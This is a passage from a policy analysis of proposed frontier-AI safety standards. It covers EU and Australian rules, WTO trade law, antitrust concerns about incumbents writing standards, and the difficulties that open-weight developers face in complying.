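| A law names the standard | the right to sell, or a fine for selling | yes, if a regulator has to approve each model before release |
| Presumption of legality | the easiest way to show that it obeys the law | no |
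| A buyer or insurer demands it | one customer, or a whole sector if all insurers agree | no, though the effect on sales can be the same |
| Membership becomes expected | customers' trust, and perhaps access to the technology | yes in effect, if only members can get the technology |

OpenAI's statement would hold if governments used the standard only to presume compliance. It fits less well with the mandatory rules the company had asked Congress for, which included "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Such a gate would test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It would be a compulsory self-check if the developer decides whether the model has passed, but an approval requirement if a regulator does. In the second case, the international standard would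 probably define the test.

OpenAI's June blueprint suggests the weaker version, since it wouldn't let CAISI block a model. But OpenAI also wanted federal law to codify recent and pending state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois. A method that one state adopts as optional guidance could therefore spread to the whole country within a few years, without anyone deciding to create a licence.

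### The European Union: a voluntary code and compulsory duties

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act states these duties in a few sentences, and the code of practice supplies the detail. For example, the code calls for a written risk report on each model by the time of its release, and in many cases for outside evaluators. Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, so it must show in another way that it meets the same duties.

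The Act reserves a full presumption of legality for harmonised standards, which are formal European standards that the Commission requests and then lists in the EU's official journal. Signing the code doesn't create that presumption, but the code is the closest substitute until a harmonised standard exists for frontier models. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

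The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them during the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to:

- require a developer to hand over documents;
- evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, with access through the developer's interface or to the source code;
- ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model;
- fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

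Withdrawal is formally requested, but a developer that ignores the request can be fined. The maximum fine is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, so a start-up with sales of €20 million could in theory be fined three-quarters of that amount. A fine that large is unlikely because the Act also requires fines to be proportionate.

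A panel of scientists can prompt an evaluation by warning the Commission about a model. Constantin reports that the panel has 60 members and has existed since 1 June. At least 80% of the members must come from the EU and its closest trading partners in Europe, with no more than three from any country. Mostly European experts will therefore decide whether to warn the Commission about a model from a developer elsewhere.

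A developer doesn't need anyone's permission to release a model in Europe, so OpenAI's description is compatible with current European law. But once the model is on sale, the developer's compliance with the code may well influence whether the Commission lets it stay on the market.

### Australia: every frontier company that wants to operate there

Australia's government announced a Voluntary AI Safety Standard in September 2024, together with a paper proposing mandatory rules for high-risk uses of AI, according to Manufacturers' Monthly's *The Federal Government announces measures to make AI safer*. Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* reports that the plan of 10 November 2026 would bind all frontier companies that want to operate in the country. The government calls the new rules the Australian AI Standards, a confusing name because they would be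 law. The regulator would probably still need technical standards that specify how companies can meet them.

Piper Alderman lists six proposed duties. Companies would have to:

1. keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
2. identify and manage serious risks;
3. allow independent evaluation of their models;
4. notify the government of incidents rapidly;
5. publish safety and security frameworks;
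6. respond to updated standards as the technology changes.

Similar European duties had applied for more than a year when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called Australia the "first mover", but Australia's plan goes further in one respect. The government accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare breach. One was to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model does harm and the company hasn't taken reasonable steps to stop it (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*). A court would have to decide what steps were reasonable, and it would probably ask whether the company had followed a recognised standard. A voluntary standard could then become important evidence in a criminal trial, even if the law didn't mention it.

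The government has yet to clarify most of what a developer needs to know. It describes frontier AI as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current capability, which doesn't help a developer decide whether a particular model counts. It hasn't said whether the legal test will use compute, capability or revenue, what counts as a serious risk, how fast "rapidly" is, or whether directors could be personally liable. It also hasn't said whether an incident report could later be used as evidence against the company that made it, although a parliamentary committee recommended protection against this. The government also needs to define "operate", because Australians can use a foreign model through a website or an American cloud provider even if its developer has no office in the country.

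The Australian AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent evaluations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government hasn't said whether a developer would have to wait for the result before release, or whether the regulator could refuse the release. If both were true, the evaluation would be a licence. The government also hasn't said whether it would accept an assessment from another country. The bill may answer some of these questions, and the government expects to introduce it in early 2027, according to cash.ch's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht*.

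Other countries may well follow. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, predicts that most governments will require some form of testing before deployment.

### What world trade rules add

The World Trade Organization (WTO) limits how far its members can use product rules to keep out foreign goods. Its *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* applies to technical regulations, which are compulsory rules about a product or how it is made. Under Article 2.4, members should base these regulations on relevant international standards where they exist, unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that follows an international standard and serves one of the agreement's listed aims, such as safety or national security, is presumed not to be an unnecessary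 obstacle to trade unless another country proves otherwise.

A dispute over sardines shows how a voluntary standard can gain real force. The EU allowed only one species, common in European waters, to be sold as "sardines". An international food standard let sellers use the name for other species if they added a qualifier, such as the country of origin. Peru, which exports a different species, challenged the EU rule and won in 2002 because the EU had not based it on the standard.

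If Australia required developers to test text systems using Singapore's proposed ISO/IEC method and another country complained, Australia would start with the presumption in its favour. If Australia invented its own method instead, it might have to explain why the international one was unsuitable. It would have a fairly good argument, because a standard that took three years to write could easily be ineffective for the latest models.

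The presumption also depends on who wrote the standard. In a later case about labels for dolphin-safe tuna, the WTO's appeal judges held that an international standard must come from a body open to all WTO members. The group behind that label did not qualify because it admitted new countries only by invitation. Standards from ISO and IEC should qualify, but the EU's code and any standards from SAFA or the ten-country network of institutes probably would not. A drafter who wants a standard to protect national laws in trade disputes therefore has a strong reason to take the text to ISO eventually, however slow the process is.

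It is unclear whether any of this applies to frontier models, because the agreement covers products but not services. Services fall under a separate treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which has weaker rules on standards.

| How the customer gets the model | Rules that probably apply | Benefit to a government of following an international standard |
|---|---|---|
| Built into a robot or medical device | goods | the presumption in Article 2.5 |
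| Downloaded as a file | disputed | depends on the answer |
| Used through the developer's website or interface | services | some weight in a dispute, but no presumption |

Using a closed model over the internet looks like buying a service, because the customer receives answers but no copy of the model. A downloaded model is more like a product, but nothing physical crosses a border, and WTO members have never settled how to classify software delivered this way. A law like the AI Act covers both cases, so the same clause could fall under different trade rules depending on how a developer sells its model. Under GATS, a country's duties also depend partly on which service sectors it has agreed to open, and governments made most of those commitments in the 1990s without frontier AI in mind.

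These rules restrain governments less than they appear to. Only another government can bring a case, and cases take years. The WTO's appeal body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing country can often avoid a final ruling by appealing. Countries can also claim an exception for their essential security interests, and many probably would for frontier AI.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

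*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed using market access to enforce an international standard. A new International AI Organization would certify countries, much as aviation authorities judge whether another country supervises its airlines properly. To earn a certificate, a country would need laws that meet the standard and a regulator able to enforce them. Member countries would refuse products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

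Every country would prefer to leave enforcement to someone else, so the scheme could make refusing uncertified imports a condition of certification. A country that kept trading with an uncertified neighbour would then risk losing its own certificate, which would make enforcing the rules the default. The organisation wouldn't need to look inside leading laboratories, because each country would inspect its own and their secrets would stay in the country.

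There is some evidence that this kind of pressure works. The US aviation authority can bar the airlines of countries that fail to meet international safety standards. In finance, the Financial Action Task Force publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering, and compliance with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. To comply, countries changed their laws and procedures, but it is much harder to tell whether money laundering has fallen, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge.

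Refusing imports hurts an exporter that needs the market more than buyers there need the product. For frontier AI, it could hurt the importing countries more. The strongest models come from the United States, whose government opposes a global regulator, and most of their nearest rivals come from China. If neither country joined, the members would have to give up most of the best models or exempt them, and exempting the two main producers would leave little of the scheme. Trager and colleagues accept that if a few key markets left, others could follow in a cascade.

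The exclusion would also be very broad. A careful developer in an uncertified country could sell nothing to members, however safe its model, because its government had failed the inspection. The ban would also cover ordinary products, such as kettles, if an uncertified model had helped to design them, and customs officers have no obvious way to check this. The sample standard in the proposal would require a licence to train any model with more than about 10^24 operations. If 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, a training run at that threshold costs about $1.4 million, so licensing would apply well beyond the few leading laboratories. According to the proposal, the threshold would need adjusting over time.

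For countries that can't afford a regulator, the organisation would monitor developers on the government's behalf and help it write rules. Aviation has a precedent. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there until the country had resolved a serious safety concern. This support would help Kenya more than a vote at ISO would, but it wouldn't help a country that members kept out for political reasons.

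Trager and colleagues think the import ban would probably survive a challenge at the WTO, if trade law applies to AI at all. But part of the usual legal analysis is whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available, and testing the model itself is a fairly obvious one. A better version of the scheme would let a developer from an uncertified country qualify through an approved foreign laboratory, and would apply only to models, not to everything companies make with them. It would put less pressure on governments, but it would be fairer and much easier to enforce.

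### One developer, two markets

Suppose a company in the United Arab Emirates trains a closed model with 3×10^25 operations and wants to sell it in Europe and Australia. It already has a safety policy under which testing becomes stricter as a model becomes more capable. (This is realistic, because GCSP describes such a policy at G42, an Emirati AI company.)

The model is above the European threshold, so the company notifies the Commission, appoints a representative in the EU and decides whether to sign the code. It runs the tests, writes its risk report and starts selling. The Commission may evaluate the model later.

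If the Australian plan has become law by then, the company has to do much of this again. The Australian regulator might require more attempts at each hacking task or a different way of grading the answers, so the European results may not count. The company also needs someone in Australia to handle incident notices, since the two governments have separate deadlines and contacts. It can reuse some text, as OpenAI does in its Frontier Governance Framework, which calls both California's catastrophic risks and Europe's systemic risks "systemic" so that one document can be used for both laws.

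With invented but plausible prices, these are the extra costs of adding Australia once the company has met the European rules:

| Situation | New tests | Reports | Lawyers and local contact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No common standard | $2 million | $300,000 | $200,000 | $2.5 million |
| Common standard, but Australia repeats the tests | $2 million | $100,000 | $200,000 | $2.3 million |
| Common standard, and Australia accepts the European results | none | $100,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |

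If the company expects to earn $1.5 million in Australia before these costs, it will enter the market only in the last case. The common standard alone saves it $200,000. Most of the saving comes from mutual recognition, although Australia could hardly agree to that without knowing how the tests were done. The most important undecided question for this company is whether Australia will accept only its own institute's assessments.

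The regulators would also have to trust whoever ran the tests. The UAE is not among the countries whose institutes OpenAI named, so the company would probably have to use a laboratory abroad. CAISI would be one candidate, but Constantin reported in September that it had no permanent director. One had left after three months, and his predecessor after four days. Given that turnover, Australia might reasonably prefer results from a laboratory in London.

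Even with full recognition, Europe might accept the model with extra safeguards while Australia refused it. The company would then lose the Australian market because of a decision about risk, but it would at least know what it had to change.

Under jurisdictional certification, the test results would matter only if the UAE had a certificate. If the UAE failed its inspection and had no certificate, the company could not sell in either market. The company could get around this by training its next model in a certified country, because the proposed import rule depends on where a model is trained. The UAE would then lose some of its AI industry, leaving its government with less to supervise.

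## Checking whether the standard favours established companies

The Emirati company could afford one full assessment, but a smaller competitor might not, and critics suspect that the leading laboratories know this. A standard can protect established companies in three ways: it can cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, require practices that only the established companies already have, or leave those companies in control of the body that writes the standard or certifies models.

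### What $20 million a year means to two companies

Suppose, using invented figures, that complying with a standard costs every developer $20 million a year. That is about 0.07% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $30 billion, but 40% for one that brings in $50 million. The smaller company would probably close or never start.

Of the $20 million, $11 million goes on building and running tests, $6 million on audits and long public reports, and $3 million on security and incident reporting. A drafter could require audits and long reports only from companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A government could also set up a shared facility that runs each company's tests for $1 million a year. Or the drafter could have each company start with short tests costing $500,000, and require more only if those tests reveal a dangerous ability.

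| Rules | Yearly cost to the $50 million company | Share of its revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Same duties for everyone | $20 million | 40% |
| Revenue threshold for audits and long reports | $14 million | 28% |
| Shared test facility | $10 million | 20% |
| Threshold and shared facility | $4 million | 8% |
| Graded duties, and the short tests find nothing dangerous | $500,000 | 1% |

The large company never spends more than 0.07%. The shared facility helps the small company more than the threshold does, but only because tests are the largest cost in this example, so a drafter needs real estimates for each cost. The small company that spends 8% in the fourth row may have a dangerous model, so exempting it would defeat the purpose of the standard. A government that wants such companies to survive may have to pay some of their compliance costs.

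Thresholds can also discourage growth. If the whole $20 million became due at $500 million in revenue, a company that grew from $499 million to $501 million would add $2 million in revenue but $20 million in costs. To avoid this, it might hold back a product or sell itself to an incumbent. Phasing in the requirements as revenue grows would remove most of that incentive.

Fixed penalties have the same effect as fixed costs. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a draft federal bill with two outside audits a year and penalties of up to $1 million a day. Thirty days of penalties at that rate would cost the large company 0.1% of its yearly revenue and the small one 60%. The draft avoids this problem by covering only the largest frontier developers, but a standard that applied the same penalties to smaller developers would put them at a disadvantage.

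Comparing compliance costs with revenue overstates the burden on some start-ups, which are funded mainly by investors. Compliance may also be a small part of their cost of competing. At the chip prices assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, so $20 million for compliance would add a seventh. In August the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, said that competition among model developers already looked healthy and that he worried more about chips, power and construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Compliance costs matter most to a company with a cheap, specialised model, which doesn't need a huge training run but still has to pay for the paperwork.

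### Requirements copied from the incumbents

Lehane explains that OpenAI introduced monitoring of everything its GPT-6 Astra model does, including its written reasoning. If drafters turned this into a general duty to monitor written reasoning, a developer whose model doesn't reason in words could not comply, even if the developer had a better way to catch misbehaviour. This could happen without anyone intending it, because drafters look for existing practices and the largest laboratories have documented the most.

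A clause that specifies a result would avoid the problem. For example, it could require a developer's monitors, however they work, to catch 95% of the violations that an assessor plants among ordinary traffic. But a small company may prefer a plain list of things to do over an open-ended demand to prove that its approach works. A standard can offer both options, as European law does for bicycle helmets.

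Testing by competitors could also favour established companies. Fladgate reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a binding agreement to stress-test each other's commercial models, and that Elon Musk wants AI laboratories to test one another's models before release. Competitors have the skill to find faults and a motive to look for them. But if regulators or buyers came to expect such tests, a new company would have to ask a rival to examine its model. Companies should always be able to get an equivalent test from an independent laboratory instead.

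### Control of the committee

A US court case shows how a company can use a safety standard against a competitor. In the early 1970s, one company dominated the market for a device that shuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. One of its executives sat on the committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers that interpreted the boiler code. He helped draft a question to the society about devices with a time delay, which a new competitor was selling. The committee's chairman wrote a reply implying that they were unsafe, and the company's salespeople used it to discourage customers from buying the competitor's device. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society itself liable.

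The other case concerned the tubes that protect electrical wiring in buildings. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association was about to vote on allowing plastic tubes. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 to 390. A company that made plastic tubes sued and won.

The steel companies had to pack the meeting because the association was open to new members. Three frontier laboratories would found SAFA, so it could start with only incumbents as members. According to 李, SAFA would also set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, so its founders would help choose which of their competitors come under the standard. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that the existing industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, has no start-up members.

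Control over certificates may matter even more than control over the standard's text. An accredited auditor that earns most of its fees from three laboratories has a reason to learn their systems first and make a newcomer wait. A six-month delay could cost a start-up more than the audit.

### The critics and their interests

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Ferguson as saying in September, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." In business, a moat is an advantage that keeps competitors out. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just asked for such an exemption, but Ferguson did not name the company.

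Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warned in Tom's Hardware against letting the companies form "a safety cartel". In the same Tom's Hardware article, Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, finds it suspicious that American laboratories want to slow down just as Chinese open-weight models undercut them on price.

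Before the summer's break-ins, Paul Nemitz (2026) had asked in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'* whether OpenAI's audit proposals were meant to create a "regulatory moat" that only rich incumbents could cross. He pointed out that OpenAI had opposed California's SB 1047, an earlier and stricter AI safety bill. He also cited an investigation by two campaign groups, which found that OpenAI and other large companies had helped weaken the EU's code of practice.

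Nemitz's examples support his broader complaint, that OpenAI says one thing and lobbies for another, better than they support the moat argument. A company that wanted high compliance costs to keep competitors out would have had good reason to support both texts. Until April, OpenAI seemed more like a company that disliked binding rules. Its support for mandatory rules since then could be a response to the break-ins, competition from cheaper models, or both.

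Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang were opposing the White House's plan for a joint regulator, not SAFA, which came later. Huang has also said that laboratories unable to contain their experiments should shut down, so he accepts that the danger can justify stopping, but not that new regulation should require it.

Nearly everyone in this argument has something to gain:

| Who | Position | Interest |
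|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | want common standards | they sell closed models, and cheaper rivals are catching up |
| Cohere | opposes rules written by US incumbents | it sells an alternative to them |
| Meta | opposed the joint regulator | a competitor that would come under rules it had not chosen |
| Nvidia | opposed the joint regulator | it sells chips to most developers and would lose sales in a slowdown |
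| Ferguson | suspicious of an exemption | an exemption would reduce his agency's power |
| Von Thun | wants governments to decide what counts as safe | none in selling AI; his institute campaigns against monopolies |
| Nemitz | doubts OpenAI's sincerity | he published a book on AI and democracy that month |

Another of Gomez's arguments clearly shows his commercial interest. In *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*, Nolan (2026) reports his warning that governments could suddenly lose access to foreign frontier models. The warning was sound, since the US government did restrict access to two Anthropic models in June, but it was also good for Cohere's sales. The laboratories' warnings about danger may likewise be both sound and good for business, so it is more useful to examine a draft standard than its sponsors' motives.

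### When rivals agree on safety

US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the justification. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", asking whether the agreement harms competition more than it helps.

If three laboratories agree on a common form for reporting break-ins, they can still compete on everything their customers pay for, so the agreement is probably legal. An agreement not to release more capable models before March would make customers wait longer for better models. That looks like a limit on output, even if the laboratories' only reason is safety.

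Safety is a weak defence if a standard is challenged under US antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings, but the court held that the law assumes competition is good and that private groups can't decide otherwise. An antitrust expert consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this precedent may prevent agencies from weighing safety against lost competition at all.

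Amodei proposed a way round the problem in his September essay. The government would "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" without having to take part in them. On 18 September, about a week after the essay appeared, paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that the companies' leaders publicly agreed to slow down and that this makes a subscription worth less. The plaintiffs accept that AI may be dangerous, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). They still have to prove an agreement, and three executives publicly endorsing Amodei's essay is fairly weak evidence of one.

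OpenAI does not think it needs an antitrust waiver to talk about safety, and Lehane said it had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Officials from both parties mostly agree. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law does not prohibit legitimate safety work. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered a meeting to any laboratory with a concern.

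Company lawyers seem less sure. Chris Meserole, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation of their models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) likewise warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter useful cooperation such as joint testing. The uncertainty grew in late 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The agencies were working on a replacement in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

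New guidance would help with much of a frontier standard. In 2014 the two agencies announced that antitrust law was no obstacle to sharing technical information about cyberattacks, and a similar statement could cover incident reports and test methods. But the 2014 statement did not cover the timing of product releases. Guidance also does not bind private plaintiffs such as the subscribers, although judges may find it persuasive.

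A 2004 US law already gives standards bodies some protection from antitrust suits. Courts must judge their standards work by the rule of reason, and a body that notifies the government in advance can be made to pay only actual damages instead of triple damages. To qualify, a body needs an open process, a balance of interests and a right of appeal. The protection doesn't extend to the companies taking part. SAFA would probably have to admit outsiders to qualify, so its founders have a selfish reason to let them in.

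Any slowdown is best left to governments. If a regulator orders every developer to wait 60 days, companies that obey have not made an agreement with each other, and outsiders can challenge the order in court.

### The Banks–Schiff bill

In July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would exempt two kinds of cooperation. Companies could share information and help each other with serious AI security risks, including theft by China, help with weapons, attacks on infrastructure and loss of control. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI if they first sent the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction.

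The bill has real safeguards against abuse. A company that relies on the exemption must prove that it acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. If the critics are right that commercial motives play a large part in the calls for a slowdown, a court that applied this test honestly would refuse the exemption. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to make AI less secure. Just Security's article, written by people who advised the bill's sponsors, describes abuse as highly unlikely.

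That confidence seems excessive for joint delays. Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) describes a "narrowly tailored antitrust safe harbor" that keeps existing protections against price-fixing and monopolization. But the clause that rules out price-fixing, market-sharing and boycotts applies only to exchanges of information. Suppose three laboratories agree to give their new models only to selected partners for 90 days. A start-up that builds on those models would lose access while the laboratories' own products kept improving. The laboratories would have to notify the Justice Department but would not need its approval. The notice would stay secret, so the start-up might never learn why it had lost access. If the laboratories could prove their purpose, the Attorney General could not stop them solely because the delay harmed competition.

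The bill would be safer for entrants if it extended the ban on boycotts to joint delays, required a summary of each notice to be published, and ended every delay after a fixed period unless the Justice Department renewed it. The AI bill has no end date, but the exemption could also be made to expire. The 2015 cybersecurity law on which the bill is modelled had a ten-year limit, and MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the law's current extension runs out on 11 December 2026.

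PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design* (2026) lists the bill as being in the Senate Judiciary Committee, which received it in July. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one, where Schiff's party will have a majority in both chambers. But the bill's supporters may have to defend it against a larger request from AI companies. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that the companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts rejected any formal exemption and preferred guidance. One recalled that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

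### How a common standard could help a newcomer

Lehane argues that frontier laboratories already largely set their own rules for the risks they create, and that public standards with independent checks would reduce their power. This is the laboratories' best reply to the charge that a standard favours established companies. Without a standard, OpenAI decides what it has to prove, and buyers may still treat its practices as the norm. But the reply depends on who writes the standard. If SAFA wrote it without public supervision, a group of companies would set the rules that each company now sets separately, and would apply them to its competitors as well.

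A common standard could also spare a new company from repeating tests in every country. If ten governments each required their own tests at $2 million, a start-up would spend $20 million to sell in all ten, or 40% of revenue for the small company in the illustration. If they all accepted one set of results, it would spend $2 million, or 4%. An established company would also save $18 million, but that would be a much smaller share of its revenue. As with the Emirati company, most of the saving depends on mutual recognition, so a drafter who wants to help new companies should give it at least as much attention as exemptions.

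A certificate also helps an unknown company more than a famous one. A hospital may buy from OpenAI because other hospitals have, but it can't judge a start-up with thirty employees without an expensive review. A respected certificate would replace part of that review. The start-up benefits only if it can afford the certificate and get it quickly. Otherwise the hospital will treat the lack of one as a warning, and the start-up will be worse off than before the standard existed.

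Fortune (2026) makes the more general point that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Aviation is one of them, but two companies, Boeing and Airbus, build most of the world's large airliners. The cost of designing an airliner probably explains more of this than certification does. Still, an industry can grow and become safer while very few new companies enter it.

### Evidence from privacy law and trade

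The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018 and provides some of the best evidence on regulation and market concentration. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and measuring visits. One week after the law took effect, use of these suppliers had fallen by 15% for visitors in the EU. Websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, including Google's and Facebook's, so market concentration rose by 17%. Both changes had faded overall by the end of 2018, but the law's effect lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely.

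In that study, the websites were the buyers, and they dropped lesser-known suppliers, apparently to reduce their own legal risk. Banks and hospitals could do the same with AI developers, even if the standard exempted small developers from every duty. It is mildly encouraging that the effect faded, but replacing a web tool takes minutes, while replacing an AI model that runs a bank's customer service could take months. A bank that had switched to an established developer might therefore not switch back.

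*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. It estimates that GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. These figures would greatly overstate the effect of a frontier standard, because one person can make an app for very little money, so a small legal cost may be enough to stop it, while a frontier developer has already committed tens of millions of dollars. The fall in new apps is still a useful warning that a standard may also keep companies from starting. A government may never hear of those companies, although it can easily count the ones that close after the standard takes effect.

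Research on trade gives a rough idea of the fixed costs of meeting standards. *The Cost of Compliance with Product Standards for Firms in Developing Countries* (Maskus, Otsuki and Wilson, 2005) used a World Bank survey of companies in 16 countries and found that meeting foreign product standards took an average one-off investment of about $425,000 per company, or 4.7% of value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services). Most of these companies made ordinary goods, so the dollar figure is a poor guide to costs for AI companies. But the survey shows that even routine standards can cost a small exporter a meaningful share of what it produces.

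*Regionalism in Standards* (Chen and Mattoo, 2008) compared trade between countries with and without agreements on standards. Common standards increased trade among the countries that adopted them but could reduce exports from countries left out. Mutual recognition helped outsiders more consistently, unless it covered only goods made inside the group. Similarly, if an AI agreement accepted a London laboratory's results only for models trained in member countries, the Emirati company would gain nothing from being tested there. The study examined countries' trade in goods rather than companies' sales of software, so the direction of its results probably applies to AI better than their size does.

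A similar study of frontier AI would be difficult because there are few developers. If two out of ten leave the market, no statistical method can reliably tell whether the standard or bad management was the cause. Governments will have to rely on records of individual cases, such as what each applicant paid and how long it waited.

### Checks for a draft

1. Estimate the yearly cost for a company with $50 million in revenue, including penalties, and compare it with the cost for the largest developer.
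2. Calculate how much a company's costs rise when it crosses each threshold.
3. Find every requirement that describes one laboratory's method, and add a way to comply by showing the same result.
4. Count the votes. If the three largest developers can pass or block a text together, change the voting rules.
5. Check whether an applicant has to show its model or test results to a competitor.
6. Set a deadline for decisions on certificates, and let applicants appeal to people who don't work for a rival.
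7. List the governments that have agreed to accept the results, wherever the developer is based.
8. Remove any agreement between companies about release dates, or have a public authority impose it openly for a fixed time.
9. After two years, publish how many new companies applied, what they paid, how long they waited and how many gave up.

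## Writing rules that open-weight developers can meet

A draft standard could contain duties that no open-weight developer can carry out, even if it keeps costs low and competitors off the committee. Most current safety practice comes from laboratories that run their models on their own computers. It relies on the developer being able to see what users do and switch the model off, which is impossible once others run their own copies of the weights (the trained parameters).

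### Six clauses and three kinds of company

A frontier standard would probably contain six main duties. In the table, a host is a company that runs someone else's open model on its own servers and sells access to it.

| Clause | Closed developer | Open-weight developer | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | can comply | can comply, but can't correct a mistake afterwards | can test the copy it serves, but knows little about the training |
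| Security of weights | can comply | can comply until release | only needs to protect versions it has changed and kept private |
| Monitoring of use | can comply | only on its own service | can comply for its own customers |
| Incident reporting | can comply | for its own training, tests and service; otherwise only what others tell it | can comply for its own service |
| Withdrawal of a faulty model | can comply | can stop offering the file and warn users | can comply for its own service |
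| Records of automated research | can comply | can comply | has little to record unless it trains models |

Open-weight developers can meet a security clause that applies only until release. They still need to protect the weights before then, because a thief may get a dangerous model that nobody has finished testing. The EU code of practice addresses this by requiring security measures until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

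Incident reporting is harder because the developer can't see what happens on other people's computers. If the deadline runs from the day the developer becomes aware of an incident, it may never start. A standard could require open-weight developers to publish a contact address and require hosts to report serious incidents to them.

Withdrawing a model helps only with users who want to cooperate. A hospital warned that its model leaks passwords will probably replace it, but a criminal who finds the model useful will keep the copy.

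Anyone who runs a downloaded model takes on the host's work, which includes access controls, logging, monitoring and adversarial testing, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. Few organisations can run the largest models themselves. The weights of Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested set-up needs at least 64 specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Most people who want to use such a model will therefore go through a host, and duties on hosts would cover them. That advantage is temporary, because models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year or less, according to a 2025 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

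### What changes when the weights are public

To limit misuse, the developer of a closed model can train it to refuse harmful requests, run separate software that blocks them, ban accounts, and fix a weakness for every user at once. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, only the refusal training remains once the weights are public, and it is often easy to remove. The model learns to refuse through changes to its weights, so someone who can change the weights further can train it to stop refusing.

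A standard should also take into account the benefits of publishing the weights. Users can keep their data on their own machines, and no provider can change or discontinue a model they depend on. Researchers can study the model's internals, as AISI's transparency team does.

Test results are also easier to check with open-weight models. A developer can publish a digital fingerprint of the model file, and a laboratory in any country can use it to confirm that it is testing the same model. Kenya's specialists could repeat a London test without asking the developer for access. With a closed model they would need permission, and the developer could change the model without changing its name. But the fingerprint matches only the original file, so a certificate tied to it would not cover altered copies.

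### What to test before an open release

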